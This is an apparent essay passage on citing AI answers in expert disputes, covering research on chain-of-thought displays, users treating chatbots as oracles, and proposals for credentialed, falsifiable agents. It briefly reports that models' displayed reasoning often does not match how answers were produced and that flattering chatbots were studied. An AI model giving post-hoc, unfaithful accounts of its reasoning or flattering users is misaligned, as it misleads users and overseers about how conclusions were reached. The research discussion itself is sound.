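Lack and colleagues blame apparent transparency. Many AI models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and companies often show users these steps or a summary of them. The steps can improve the answer, but they don't always match the process that produced it, so users may wrongly believe they have seen how the system works. Lack and colleagues argue that the steps make a system seem to think like a person, and that widespread beliefs about the superiority of machines then make it seem worth obeying.

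They draw on several earlier experiments rather than a new one. In one, clinicians saw AI outputs with explanations, some of which contradicted known medical facts, and some of the clinicians concluded that the model must know something they didn't. In another, people trusted an AI's answers more when it gave citations, even random ones. The effect varies between people. In a study of skin diagnosis, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice.

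Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking models for their reasons at all. That seems too strong for experts in a dispute. If an AI says that a proof fails because two objects on page 40 are not the same, a mathematician can check page 40, and it doesn't matter whether the AI reached its answer that way. Their warning applies when people can't check the reasons, or don't bother to.

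People seem to ask for verdicts most readily in their private lives. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether to quit a job or whether a text message means a friend is upset. They counted users as treating the AI as an oracle, in a looser sense of the word, if they asked it for an interpretation, a judgement, a decision or a finished piece of writing. Asking "What should my fitness goals be?" counts, but asking how to choose fitness goals doesn't.

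In two public collections of chatbot conversations, more than 90 per cent of the personal requests about what to believe were of this kind, compared with roughly half of those about what to do. Fifty-two people also gave Cheng and colleagues an analysis of their own chat histories, covering 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily over that period. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role in which they most often used AI, and 23 said they used it more than they would like.

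They then ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a personal decision with a partner. Oracle requests made up 20.0 per cent of the messages people sent to a partner they knew to be an AI, against 11.1 per cent when they believed the partner was human. The supposed humans were also AI models, so some of the difference may have come from how the partners wrote. In logs from a separate three-week study of 1,015 people, those who talked to a flattering chatbot made such requests slightly more often than those who talked to a balanced one (5.4 against 4.4 per cent of messages). But the rate was similar, at 5.5 per cent, for a chatbot that contradicted its users, so flattery can't be the only cause. An AI that clearly sides with or against its users may lead them to ask it for more verdicts.

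These results have limits. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies were Americans recruited online, and the 52 were those left from the 932 who started the survey. An AI sorted the messages, although human raters mostly agreed with it. The counts also show only what people asked for. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband may ignore the answer, or use it to find out what she wanted to hear, as people sometimes do with a coin toss. Expert disputes are also different, because the experts have evidence and their reputations are at stake. But if people get used to asking an AI for verdicts about their own lives, they may find it natural to cite its verdicts in arguments with others.

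### What would make the appeal stronger

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, propose ways to make AI agents more trustworthy, many of which match questions that Walton would have us ask. To establish which model is speaking, they suggest hard-to-forge credentials that record an agent's owner, version and main training data. Signed records could show how a piece of content was produced. An opponent would then know that a screenshot was genuine and complete, but not that the answer was right, since an unreliable model can have valid credentials.

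They would also test a model's competence in each field before people rely on it there. Among other things, a model should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, explain why a debate exists, and recognise when experts have reached a firm consensus despite a vocal fringe. Such a model would be very useful to onlookers. But the two sides of an expert dispute may disagree about who the fringe is, as they do over Mochizuki's proof, and an examiner then couldn't mark the model's answer without taking a side.

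The most promising proposal is *falsifiability*, by which Marchal and colleagues mean that an agent should present its claims in a form that lets other people prove them wrong. On request, it should explain which tools it used, how it chose its sources and how it weighed conflicting evidence. It should also state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. They admit that today's models often produce a plausible story after the fact instead of their actual reasoning, and that long explanations can make people trust a system more than they should. The stated conditions are still valuable. If an AI concluded that Corollary 3.12 fails, but added that it would follow if two particular objects were distinct, both camps would know what to examine next, even if neither trusted the AI.

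Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two trustworthy agents give conflicting information, a third might examine both their records and decide between them. This brings back the regress of credentials, and if models share mistakes, the third may side with the agent whose mistake it would also have made. Recording the third agent's own reasoning would help, because people could audit it.

Most of this infrastructure doesn't exist yet, but the number theorist could improve her argument without it. She could publish the model's name and version, the date and the whole conversation. She could ask whether the corollary follows without suggesting an answer, invite her colleague to ask the question in his own words, and find out what would change the AI's verdict. If the AI pointed to a line where the proof fails, and she could follow the objection herself, she could show him the line and wouldn't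 need to mention the AI.

If she couldn't follow it, she should claim less. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes Virginia Leavell's finding that experts who over-amplify an AI's output risk creating illusions of certainty. The number theorist could say that a model with no track record on disputes like this reached the same conclusion as Scholze and Stix, and that she can't tell whether it adds anything to their argument. Her colleague probably wouldn't change his mind, and that evidence would give him no strong reason to.
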